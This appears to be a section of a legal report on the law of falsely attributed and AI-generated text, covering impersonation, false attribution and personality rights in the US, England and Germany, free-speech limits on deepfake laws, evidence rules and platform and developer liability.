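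The other American claims each fall short too:

- The publicity statute requires a use for advertising or trade, and a free website without advertisements probably isn't one.
- The Lanham Act also needs a commercial use. In 1992 it helped Stephen King stop a film company from selling *The Lawnmower Man* as "Stephen King's", since the film had little to do with his story.
- Section 1202 of the Copyright Act prohibits giving a false author's name, but only if the aim is to assist or conceal copyright infringement.
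- Section 106A of the same act lets an artist stop people from naming her as the author of a work of visual art she did not create. Writing is not included.

So a columnist can't object to a false byline on a dull essay under the right that lets a painter object to a false signature on a dull painting. Courts have not always been so strict. In 1883, a federal judge remarked that an author could stop others from publishing work under his name that he hadn't written, in a case that Mark Twain lost over the use of his pen name. Few modern plaintiffs have been able to rely on that remark alone.

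A New York prosecutor could argue that the owner committed criminal impersonation, because he gained some respectability by posing as Petrie. But a prosecutor seems very unlikely to think the case worth bringing.

In 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found several books on Amazon under her name that she believed AI had written. Amazon at first asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, and removed the books after she complained publicly. Unlike Petrie, Friedman could at least point to sales.

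### England's right against false attribution

Section 84 of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author, even by implication. The person does not have to be a professional writer or prove any loss, and the right lasts until 20 years after their death.

The act's other rights for authors, to receive credit and to object to mutilation of their work, do not apply to computer-generated works. Section 84 has no such exception, so the website's owner could not avoid liability by saying that a model wrote the essay.

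However, it covers only work that someone issues or communicates to the public, so it would not cover a fake confession sent privately to Petrie's editor. It also requires a "work" and an "author", and a single invented sentence in somebody else's article may not meet that requirement. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), decided under an earlier version of the law, a newspaper ran an article as if the singer Dorothy Squires had told her own story, and she won for both libel and false attribution. A whole invented interview therefore probably counts, but the single quotation attributed to Petrie probably doesn't.

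In the best-known case, the Conservative politician Alan Clark, who had published bestselling diaries, sued the Evening Standard over a weekly parody called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". The parody began after the party selected him to stand for parliament in Kensington and Chelsea, and it ran with his photograph. A line in bold type named the real author, the journalist Peter Bradshaw, and many of the events were absurd. The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name* reported that Clark was not trying to stop parodies of his diaries, but objected that the Evening Standard did not make clear that he hadn't written this one.

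In January 1998 Mr Justice Lightman ruled for Clark on both false attribution and passing off, the claim against a business that misleads people into thinking its goods or services are somebody else's. According to The Independent, the judge concluded that the format deceived a substantial number of readers. It was no defence that they would have understood if they had been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent".

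The case note *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* adds that the deception had to be more than momentary, and that the parody depended on creating enough confusion but not too much. Passing off also requires the plaintiff to have a reputation worth protecting and to show damage to it, as Clark could, whereas section 84 would protect an unknown person just as well.

### Germany's right of personality

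German courts protect people against invented quotations through the general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development. This right covers much more than reputation. In 1961 a weekly magazine published an "exclusive interview" about the private life of Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, that a freelancer had made up. The civil courts awarded her damages even though the civil code then allowed money for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for it. The publisher complained that the judges had rewritten the law, but in 1973 the Constitutional Court upheld the award and held that judges could develop a code from 1900 to protect a constitutional right.

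The Constitutional Court went further in 1980, in a case brought by the politician Erhard Eppler. It accepted that the right can cover an invented statement that is neither insulting nor private, because people may decide for themselves how to appear in public. Eppler lost on the facts, but on the same day the novelist Heinrich Böll won a case against a television commentator who had misquoted him. The court reasoned that a quotation is an especially sharp weapon because it uses the speaker's own words as evidence against him. It also required critics to make clear when they are giving their own reading of an ambiguous passage. The court in *Masson* took a similar view of quotation marks eleven years later, but Böll did not have to prove that the commentator knew the quotations were wrong.

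Under this approach, Petrie could probably get a German court to order the zoning essay taken down. Money is harder to get, because courts award it only for a serious violation that a correction or an order to stop cannot put right.

### The Schumacher interview

Michael Schumacher, the seven-time Formula One champion, has not appeared in public since he suffered a brain injury while skiing in December 2013. In April 2023 the German magazine Die Aktuelle put him on its cover with the words "Michael Schumacher, the first interview!" The magazine added on the cover that the interview sounded "deceptively real", according to theScore's *Schumacher's family wins case against publisher over fake AI interview*. Readers learned only at the end of the article that the chatbot service Character.ai had generated the answers, according to Mezha.Media's *Michael Schumacher's family receives compensation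 for interview generated by artificial intelligence* (2024).

The publisher, Funke, apologised and dismissed the editor. *Funke-Chefredakteurin fliegt wegen Fake-Schumi-Interview*, in the German trade magazine W&V, quotes the company calling the article tasteless and misleading.

News reports in May 2024 put the family's compensation at €200,000, and that figure is well supported. The money came from a settlement, so no court set the amount or decided whether the interview violated Schumacher's rights. Some reports nevertheless described the payment as a court victory, and Cyprus Mail's *Schumacher's family win compensation for AI interview* (2024) mentions both a judgment of the Munich Labour Court and a settlement. Ananova's *Schumacher Family Awarded GBP 170,000 In Compensation Over AI-Fabricated Interview* explains that the labour court was hearing the editor's dispute over her dismissal,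 and that the payment came to light there. Jedikovska, in *German magazine in £170k payout over AI-generated Schumacher interview*, also reports that Funke settled after the family threatened legal action.

He would very likely have won. The words were invented, as Soraya's were, and German awards for fake interviews had grown since her case. In 1994 Germany's highest civil court held, in a case over an invented interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco, that damages should be large enough to deter publishers from inventing interviews to increase sales. A Hamburg court then awarded her much more than Soraya had received.

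| Case | What somebody invented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spahn, New York, 1967 | Dialogue in a biography | $10,000 and an order against the book |
| Cantrell, United States, 1974 | An encounter with a reporter | $60,000 |
| Moore, England, 1972 | A singer's own story in a newspaper | £4,300 for libel, £100 for false attribution |
| Clark, England, 1998 | A politician's diary | An order to change the presentation, plus legal costs |
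| Soraya, Germany, 1973 | An interview | DM 15,000 |
| Caroline of Monaco, Germany, 1996 | An interview and other false stories | DM 180,000 |
| Schumacher, Germany, 2024 | An interview by a chatbot | A reported €200,000 settlement |

The £100 awarded in *Moore* may be the best guide to the damages for falsely attributing a dull essay to someone in England. Claims that don't require harm usually bring small damages when there was none, and most people in Petrie's position would sue to get an order removing their name.

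### How clear a label has to be

A clear label defeats most of these claims, because they depend on readers believing that the person spoke or wrote the words. *Masson* lists signs that quotations are not literal, such as a note that the work is historical fiction. But courts judge a label by what readers take from the whole presentation. The Evening Standard lost despite printing Bradshaw's name in bold, because Clark's name and photograph were more prominent. Die Aktuelle's disclosure was even weaker, because anyone who saw only the cover, or stopped reading halfway, would have missed it. In Germany, even an obvious label might not be enough for invented answers about Schumacher's health, because the right of personality also protects private life.

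The label's wording matters as much as its size. "Written with AI" under the zoning essay would not help the website's owner much, because a reader who noticed it could still believe that Petrie had asked a model to draft the essay and approved the result, as many writers now do. The order in Clark's case required the newspaper to make clear that he was not the author, and a label that does the same is safer for text in a real person's name.

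## Free-speech limits on punishing false attribution

In England, Joan Petrie could sue over a dull essay falsely published under her name without showing that it harmed her. An American law giving her the same right, or making the false byline a crime, would have to satisfy the First Amendment, which generally bars the government from punishing a lie just because it is a lie.

### The false Medal of Honor

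In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, introduced himself at a meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. Neither claim was true. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, punishable by up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. They did not have to prove that he gained anything from the lie or that anyone believed it.

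The Supreme Court struck down the act by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The government had argued that false statements have no value and deserve protection only where punishing them would deter people from saying true things. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, replied that the Court had never faced a law that "targets falsity and nothing more". He reasoned that if the government could punish this lie, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects. He also thought public ridicule had already countered Alvarez's lie.

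Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent in United States v. Alvarez that the Stolen Valor Act put no valuable speech at risk. Alvarez's lawyer had been unable to name a true statement that the act would discourage. That is a good argument for punishing lies about medals, but it would be a poor one for banning writing in someone else's voice, which novelists and satirists do all the time.

Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan cast the deciding votes. They thought a narrower law could achieve Congress's aim, and Congress passed one in 2013. The new act makes the lie a crime only if the speaker tells it to get money, property or another tangible benefit.

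### Lies the government can punish

All the justices accepted that many laws against lying are constitutional. Kennedy mentioned defamation, fraud (including lies told to get a job offer), perjury, false statements to government officials and impersonating a government officer. Laws against these protect something besides the truth, such as somebody's money or a court's ability to reach a fair verdict.

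Most of the offences that cover falsely signed text are therefore unlikely to be struck down under *Alvarez*. The payroll email is fraud, and the section 912 ban on posing as a federal official is one of the laws Kennedy distinguished from the Stolen Valor Act. The law is less settled on impersonating a private person without seeking money, but Breyer noted that many laws against lying require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims, and the fake confession of plagiarism has an obvious victim. New York's highest court upheld several of Raphael Golb's impersonation convictions two years after *Alvarez*, over Chief Judge Lippman's objection that the statute was too broad.

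New York's forgery statute is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because the state courts read "deceive" broadly enough to cover a harmless lie about who wrote a letter, which is close to what the Stolen Valor Act punished. The Second Circuit's narrower reading in *Golb* avoids the problem.

The dull essay is the hardest of Petrie's cases to fit into an accepted category. A legislature could argue that a false byline, unlike a false claim to a medal, takes away a particular person's choice of what to put her name to. Congress already gives painters a similar right. The counterargument is that if the essay does not harm her reputation or cost her money, the law would be punishing only the lie. A civil right to have her name removed would be much more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than a criminal penalty, but no American legislature seems to have tried such a right for prose.

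### A ban on writing "in the voice of" a real person

Suppose a state legislature, alarmed by fake emails, passes a law that reads, "No person may publish or send text that a computer has written in the voice of a real person." The payroll fraudster could ask a court to strike it down as overbroad, even though a narrower law could punish him. A law is unconstitutionally overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately punish. Judges let him raise other people's rights because those people might give up writing rather than risk prosecution to challenge the law.

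A court would find that the law covers the payroll email and the fake confession, but also a labelled parody of Petrie's column, a novelist's invented letter from Abraham Lincoln, a speech that a senator asked an aide to draft with a model, and a model's imitation of a columnist that a student hands in for a lesson on style. Far more people write things like the last four than send fake confessions, so the court would almost certainly strike the law down.

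The legislature could fix the law by adding requirements one at a time. Each column in the table includes the requirements of the columns before it.

| Text written by a model | Any text in a real person's voice | Without that person's consent | A reasonable reader would believe the person wrote it | The sender intends fraud or real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll email in Petrie's name | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
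| Fake confession of plagiarism | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Friend's thank-you notes while she is ill | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Legal |
| Deadpan parody with no label | Illegal | Illegal | Sometimes illegal | Rarely illegal |
| Labelled parody | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Lincoln's letter in a novel | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Student's exercise in a columnist's style | Illegal | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
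| Speech that a senator approved | Illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The repaired ban in the last column is roughly New York's criminal impersonation offence limited to computer-written text, so almost nothing about it is new.

The phrase "in the voice of" also creates a vagueness problem. A law is unconstitutionally vague if people cannot tell what it prohibits. A writer who asks a model for a dry column about a mayor could not know whose voice a prosecutor would say it imitates.

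### The parody police page

Requiring intent and applying a reasonable-reader test still leaves the problem of deadpan parody. The Supreme Court gave parody strong protection in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock advertisement, labeled a parody in small print, with an invented interview in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Court unanimously reversed the award, holding that a public figure cannot recover for such distress without proving a false statement of fact made knowingly or recklessly.

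Anthony Novak's case was harder because he had not labeled his parody as one. In 2016 he created a Facebook page that copied the name and photograph of the police department in Parma, Ohio. One post announced a job opening and strongly encouraged minorities not to apply. Another offered teenagers free abortions in a police van. About a dozen people phoned the police about the page. When the department warned on its real page that his was fake, Novak copied the warning onto his own page. He also deleted readers' comments pointing out that the page was fake. He took the page down after about 12 hours.

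The police arrested Novak anyway, and he spent four days in jail. Prosecutors charged him under an Ohio law against using a computer to disrupt police operations, and a jury acquitted him. He then sued the city and the officers. In 2019 the federal appeals court for Ohio let most of his claims go ahead, holding that parody has to be clear to a reasonable reader, not to the "most gullible person on Facebook".

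Novak lost in *Novak v. City of Parma* (2022), when the same court gave the officers qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. No earlier case had settled whether copying the official warning and deleting the comments were protected speech, so the officers could reasonably have thought they had grounds to arrest him. The judges doubted, though, that the page was worth prosecuting. The satirical newspaper The Onion filed a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that parody works by briefly fooling readers and that labeling it up front would ruin it. The Court declined to hear the case in February 2023.

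Novak's case is difficult for impersonation law because his posts were too absurd for most people to believe, but he also deleted comments that gave away the joke. That looks like an attempt to keep readers fooled, but it is weak proof of an intent to harm, because a comedian also has reason to delete such comments. Suppose someone used a model to run a page of absurd columns as "Joan Petrie" and deleted every comment calling it fake. If a jury had to find that he intended to do her real harm, it would probably acquit him. Like Novak, he could still spend several days in jail first, and might get no compensation.

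### California's two election laws

No court seems to have ruled on a law aimed specifically at AI-written text, but several have ruled on election deepfake laws. The same court struck down two California laws of September 2024 for different reasons. Both laws followed a dispute over a video by Christopher Kohls, which used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled it a parody, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and later signed the laws, and Kohls sued within minutes.

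The first law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive election content within 72 hours of a user's report, according to the brief that the law firm Cahill (2026) filed for X, one of the platforms that challenged the law. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on that ground, and Mendez did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

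California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026. No decision had been reported by early December. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026) also argues that AB 2655 is overbroad and vague, partly because platforms would have had 36 hours to respond to a report and judge whether the content might hurt a candidate's prospects. Those arguments will matter if the appeals court reverses the ruling on Section 230. Otherwise, the case will offer little guidance on punishing the person who made a fake, since Section 230 does not protect people from liability for their own posts.

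The second law, AB 2839, applied to the people who made and shared the content. It prohibited "materially deceptive" audio or visual media that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not done or said, if it was reasonably likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Mendez held that the prohibition violated the First Amendment and explained why in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

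Because the law singled out speech by its subject and viewpoint, California had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant showing that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and cited the fake Biden robocalls as a real example. But he found the law too broad in several ways:

- It punished fakes that might harm a candidate, but not fakes that made one look better.
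- It did not require anyone to have believed the fake or suffered an injury.
- Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, including over a repost, whereas defamation law lets only the injured person sue.
- It allowed satire only with a disclaimer, which could fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke".

The judge also found the law too vague because nobody could say in advance whether a fake video would harm a candidate's prospects. A video of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might win her some votes and lose her others. California's lawyer declined to say whether the law covered the Harris video.

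The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) defends AB 2839 as a ban on deepfakes that impersonate candidates or election officers, which would bring it closer to the laws that *Alvarez* left in place. The Electronic Privacy Information Center also compared it to impersonation law, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly." This seems right, since ordinary impersonation statutes require the impostor to intend some benefit or harm.

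The order protects only Kohls and the other plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. The appeal concerns the platform law, so the First Amendment ruling seems likely to stand.

### Montana and Minnesota

A Montana judge reached a similar result in September 2026. Montana required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). A political committee had mailed flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state. The judge found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. The order is preliminary and protects only the committee and its treasurer, former legislator Dan Bartel, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

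Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days of an election in order to influence voters, according to aiforlawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, asked for an order blocking it during their lawsuit. A federal appeals court refused in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking.

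X brought its own case under the First Amendment and Section 230. The judge put the constitutional claims on hold until the other appeal was over. In December 2025 she rejected X's early request for a ruling on Section 230 because the company had not shown that Minnesota's law was likely to harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). None of these rulings decided whether the law is constitutional, so its survival so far gives little assurance that a similar law would be upheld.

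### Laws about conduct and laws about technology

The rulings on fraud and on election deepfakes seem to support FIRE's preference for laws about harmful conduct over laws about a technology, but several laws that don't mention any technology have also failed in court. The Stolen Valor Act covered a spoken boast at a meeting, and the New York harassment statute that the court struck down in *Golb* covered ordinary letters. In August 2026 a federal appeals court blocked Minnesota from enforcing its general law on election misinformation against a conservative group, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026).

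A law limited to one technology can also survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Ex parte Bradshaw* (2016), a Texas appeals court upheld the state's online impersonation felony, which is limited to websites but requires a harmful purpose. Mendez's main objections to AB 2839 would apply equally to a law that let any voter sue over an unflattering drawing, whether or not AI was involved.

The older offences therefore withstand free-speech challenges mostly because they require harm or a harmful purpose. A law that names AI is still harder to defend, because the state must explain why a forged letter is worse when a model writes it. The state could point to the number of letters one person can now send. That is a reasonable argument for punishing mass impersonation more heavily, but a weak one for making a single letter illegal only if a computer wrote it.

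A statute on falsely signed text would have the best chance of surviving a free-speech challenge if it applied only to people who knowingly present a text as a real person's own without that person's consent, and who intend both to make readers believe it and to cause a specific harm, such as fraud or serious damage to reputation. The statute should apply equally to flattering and hostile fakes, and only the people harmed should be able to bring private lawsuits. It should not require a label on parody, because it would already exclude parody that no reasonable reader would believe.

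Such a statute would still not cover the email falsely announcing that a mayoral candidate has withdrawn, unless its list of harms included interference with voting. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to lies that actually interfere with voters, or to demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. The withdrawal email is as easy to disprove as a lie about voting procedure, though it is not quite one, and it could lead people to waste their votes. A narrow ban on it might well survive a free-speech challenge, but Minnesota's difficulty with its misinformation law is a reason for caution.

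## Finding the sender, and the liability of platforms and AI developers

Laws against falsely signed text do little for a victim who cannot find out who sent it. Suppose Joan Petrie discovers two fakes on the same morning. Someone has emailed her editor the confession of plagiarism in her name from a free webmail address. An account with her name and photograph has posted on a social network that the tenants of a Bronx building deserved to lose their homes. She needs to convince people that she wrote neither and to get the post removed. A lawsuit would take longer and may cost more than she can recover.

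### Identifying an anonymous sender

Petrie should ask her editor to keep the original email, because a forwarded copy usually loses the headers, which record the servers that handled the message. She should also ask the webmail company and the social network to preserve their records, since companies routinely delete login data.

Neither company is likely to name the account holder just because she asks. She would normally sue "John Doe", a stand-in for the unknown sender, and ask the judge for permission to serve subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). The webmail company can supply any recovery phone number and the internet addresses the user logged in from. Each address belongs to an internet provider, so she needs a second subpoena to learn which customer was using it. That may lead only to a household, a café, or a VPN service that hides its customers' addresses.

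The federal Stored Communications Act bars the webmail company from giving a private litigant the contents of the sender's messages, but police can get them with a warrant. Police could also try to get the sender's prompts from an AI company. A prompt asking for a confession "that will get Joan Petrie fired" would prove intent better than anything in the email.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so judges require more than an accusation before they unmask a speaker. Many use the test a New Jersey appeals court set out in *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001). The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements she is suing over, and produce evidence for her claim. The judge then weighs the strength of her case against the speaker's interest in staying anonymous. Petrie could probably pass this test for both fakes by swearing that she wrote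 neither and that she never plagiarised. She would probably fail it for the unsigned rent-control essay, because she has no good claim against its publisher.

Section 512(h) of the Copyright Act lets copyright owners get a subpoena from a court clerk, without suing first, to identify someone who posted an infringing copy. If the fake post had reproduced a poem that Petrie wrote and owned, she could identify the poster faster than she can now, when he has only used her name.

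### Senders abroad and the cost of a lawsuit

An American subpoena generally can't compel a foreign email service with no U.S. presence. Petrie could ask a court to send a formal request abroad, often under the Hague Evidence Convention, but this can take many months, and some countries refuse broad requests. Even a judgment against a named sender is worth little if he has no U.S. assets and his own country's courts won't enforce it.

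Many victims with good claims would be right not to sue. Two rounds of subpoenas can easily cost thousands of dollars in legal fees, and much more if the sender hires a lawyer to fight them, while the likely awards are modest. The three New Hampshire voters who sued over the fake Biden robocalls got $7,500 each, from a defendant whose identity was already public. A false confession of plagiarism is a serious libel against a journalist, so Petrie might win far more, but only if the sender could pay.

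Reporting the fakes to the police is free and gives investigators a reason to use their stronger powers, though they may decide one email isn't worth the effort. But payroll fraud leaves money to trace. If the newspaper contacts its bank and the FBI quickly, the bank and the FBI can sometimes freeze the transfer before anyone has identified the sender.

### Proving that she did not write it

If the newspaper fires Petrie over the confession and she sues, the newspaper may offer the email as evidence that she wrote it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the email is hers. Under Rule 901(b)(4), it can rely on the email's contents, "internal patterns" and other distinctive characteristics, together with the circumstances. The drafters' original note on the rule says that "Language patterns may indicate authenticity or its opposite."

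Two appeals court decisions show how judges apply this. In *United States v. Siddiqui* (2000), the court accepted emails as a defendant's because they came from his address, used his nickname and showed knowledge of his affairs. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors relied on a social media profile with the defendant's name, photograph and personal details. The court threw out the conviction because they didn't have enough evidence that he had created the profile. *Vayner* would help Petrie against both fakes, since anyone can open an account in her name.

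Petrie's dry manner would count against her, though it shouldn't count for much now that a model can imitate it. Facts known only to her and her editor would be better evidence, because a model can't learn them from her published work.

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a possible new rule on AI fakes from the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party who challenges an item as AI-made would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) requires. The draft's definition of generative AI includes systems that create text.

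The draft has an odd gap for someone in Petrie's position, because it raises the standard only if a generative model made the fake. If a spiteful colleague typed the confession himself, the lower standard still applies, and Petrie can't know which happened. The committee singles out AI because anybody can now produce a convincing fake with little effort. That explains why judges should look harder at documents in general, but not why a handmade forgery should be easier to admit.

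The committee does not plan to adopt the rule yet. It found few cases in which courts faced possible deepfakes, and only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported dealing with the issue. It wanted to keep a draft ready and consult technologists at its fall 2026 meeting. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules project.

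Waiting hurts people like Petrie, but making evidence easy to challenge would also help liars. Someone who really sent an embarrassing email could blame a model and make the other side pay to prove otherwise. The draft's first step is meant to prevent that. Furman also points to *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court agreed that a defendant could not show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in his case.

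### What AI detectors can prove

Petrie might run the confession through an AI-text detector. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written. Detectors have improved a lot since, and Pangram made few mistakes in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, except on imitations from fine-tuned models. But a three-line email gives a detector much less text to analyze than those passages did, so the same error rates may not apply.

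The login records for the webmail account are much better evidence of who sent the email than an AI detector's result, which is another reason to ask for them early. Even a perfect detector could show only whether a model composed the confession. Petrie might have asked a model to draft a difficult message for her, and a result of "human" would not show that she wrote it.

A detector's score may also reach the jury without anyone who can explain it. If an expert testifies about the score, Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. The law is less clear if the editor just testifies that he pasted the email into a website and it came back "98% AI". Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a Vanderbilt law professor. He thinks the existing rules let courts deter and detect AI forgeries but leave a gap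 when non-expert witnesses report an AI tool's results.

The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the standards for experts to machine output. After mixed public comments, it revised the draft so that the party relying on the AI would ordinarily have to bring an expert. In May 2026 it set the revised version aside for more study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

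### Why the platform can leave the post up

Under Section 230, a website is not liable as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The leading case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), involved something close to impersonation. In 1995 an unknown person advertised offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing on an AOL bulletin board and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received many abusive calls and complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told it about the posts.

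Courts have applied the same protection to fake profiles. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend posed as him on the dating app Grindr and sent hundreds of men to his home and workplace. Herrick repeatedly asked Grindr for help, then sued, arguing that the app was a defective product. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2019. Petrie's suit against the social network over the fake post would almost certainly fail too.

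Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state's right of publicity counts as intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that only federal intellectual property law counts. The Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that a state right of publicity does count, in a case about a newscaster's photograph used in online advertisements. The exception for intellectual property could therefore help a person whose name is used in a fake advertisement, but it won't help with a malicious post that sells nothing.

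Platforms may now have to spend more to win these cases. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick at Techdirt thinks this removes the law's main benefit, which was ending bad cases as early as possible.

### Getting fake text taken down

Platforms usually respond to copyright notices, because prompt removal protects them from liability for a user's infringement. But Petrie owns no copyright in a post she didn't write. A notice would work if the post copied sentences she owned the rights to, though her newspaper may own the rights to her columns. If she knowingly made a false copyright claim to get the post removed, she could owe the poster damages.

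The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 has a stronger removal rule. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers only visual depictions, so if someone publishes a sexual confession in Petrie's name with no picture, she can't use the act to have it removed. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, also contains takedown and subpoena provisions, but they cover voices and likenesses.

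Her best hope is usually the platform's own ban on impersonation. Reporting the account is free and needs no lawyer, but the platform can make a mistake or ignore her, and she has little legal recourse if it does. Removal also works less well for text than for pictures, because software can recognise copies of a known image, while a model can reword a post in seconds. Nobody can take down the fake confession already in the inboxes of the editor and anyone he forwarded it to.

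European law gives her more leverage over the platform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that learns about illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. In 2024 an appeals court in Frankfurt ruled for Renate Künast, a German politician, over an invented quotation that circulated on Facebook with her picture. The court held that Facebook had to remove posts with equivalent content without waiting for her to report each one. Meta appealed the ruling.

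### When the company's own model wrote the text

Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a model's invented claim about a public figure is hard to attribute to a provider because the user did not control the output, the developer did not write that particular response, and the model is not a legal person.

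At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content such as poetry and polemics, according to GZERO Media. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that judges seem increasingly reluctant to dismiss such cases early on Section 230 grounds.

Two rulings that the same judge issued on the same day in March 2026 come closest to addressing AI text. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both. Investors had lost money after seeing fraudulent stock advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, they alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to apply Section 230. He wrote that the language would not have existed without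 the scammers but was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, so Section 230 defeated their claims.

In June the judge dismissed *Bouck* after all, under a federal statute that bars many state-law class actions over securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write false statements that led people to buy shares, the case was really about securities fraud.

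Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers who disagree with the ruling on Section 230, argue that a generative tool works the same way whether or not its user has an unlawful purpose, so a company should be no more liable for it than for other neutral tools. This argument is stronger when a user asks a chatbot for a confession by Petrie, because the user supplies the false name and the false accusation, which make the email unlawful. The model adds fluent prose that would be harmless in a novel. The argument is weaker for the quotation in the trade magazine, which the model made up without the author's knowledge. A developer should find it much harder to attribute that quotation to "another" provider.

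Congress has not settled whether Section 230 gives AI companies immunity for content their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that it does not, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, according to Fortune (2025). Even without that immunity, a plaintiff would need a valid claim. A chatbot company that shows a draft only to the user who requested it hasn't sent anything to Petrie's editor, so Petrie would have to show that the company was responsible for helping the sender.

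### What a toolmaker has to know

People who help with a crime can be as guilty as those who commit it, but usually only if they know about it and mean to help. The table compares a company whose general-purpose chatbot sometimes writes fakes with one that sells a tool for posing as other companies' executives.

| Legal route | What it requires of the toolmaker | General-purpose chatbot | Tool for posing as executives |
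|---|---|---|---|
| Aiding a federal crime | Help, with intent that the crime succeed | Almost certainly not liable | Probably liable |
| New York's basic criminal facilitation offence | Belief that it is probably helping someone who intends a crime, and help that leads to a felony | Probably not liable | Liable if a customer commits a felony |
| Civil aiding and abetting of fraud | Knowledge of the fraud and substantial help | Probably not liable | Probably liable |
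| Negligence | A duty to the victim and a failure to take reasonable care | Unsettled | A strong case |

The Supreme Court has recently made it hard to sue companies merely because they know that some customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services like anyone else. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), it held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun makers aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew would break the law. The developer of a chatbot that writes millions of ordinary emails is in a similar position.

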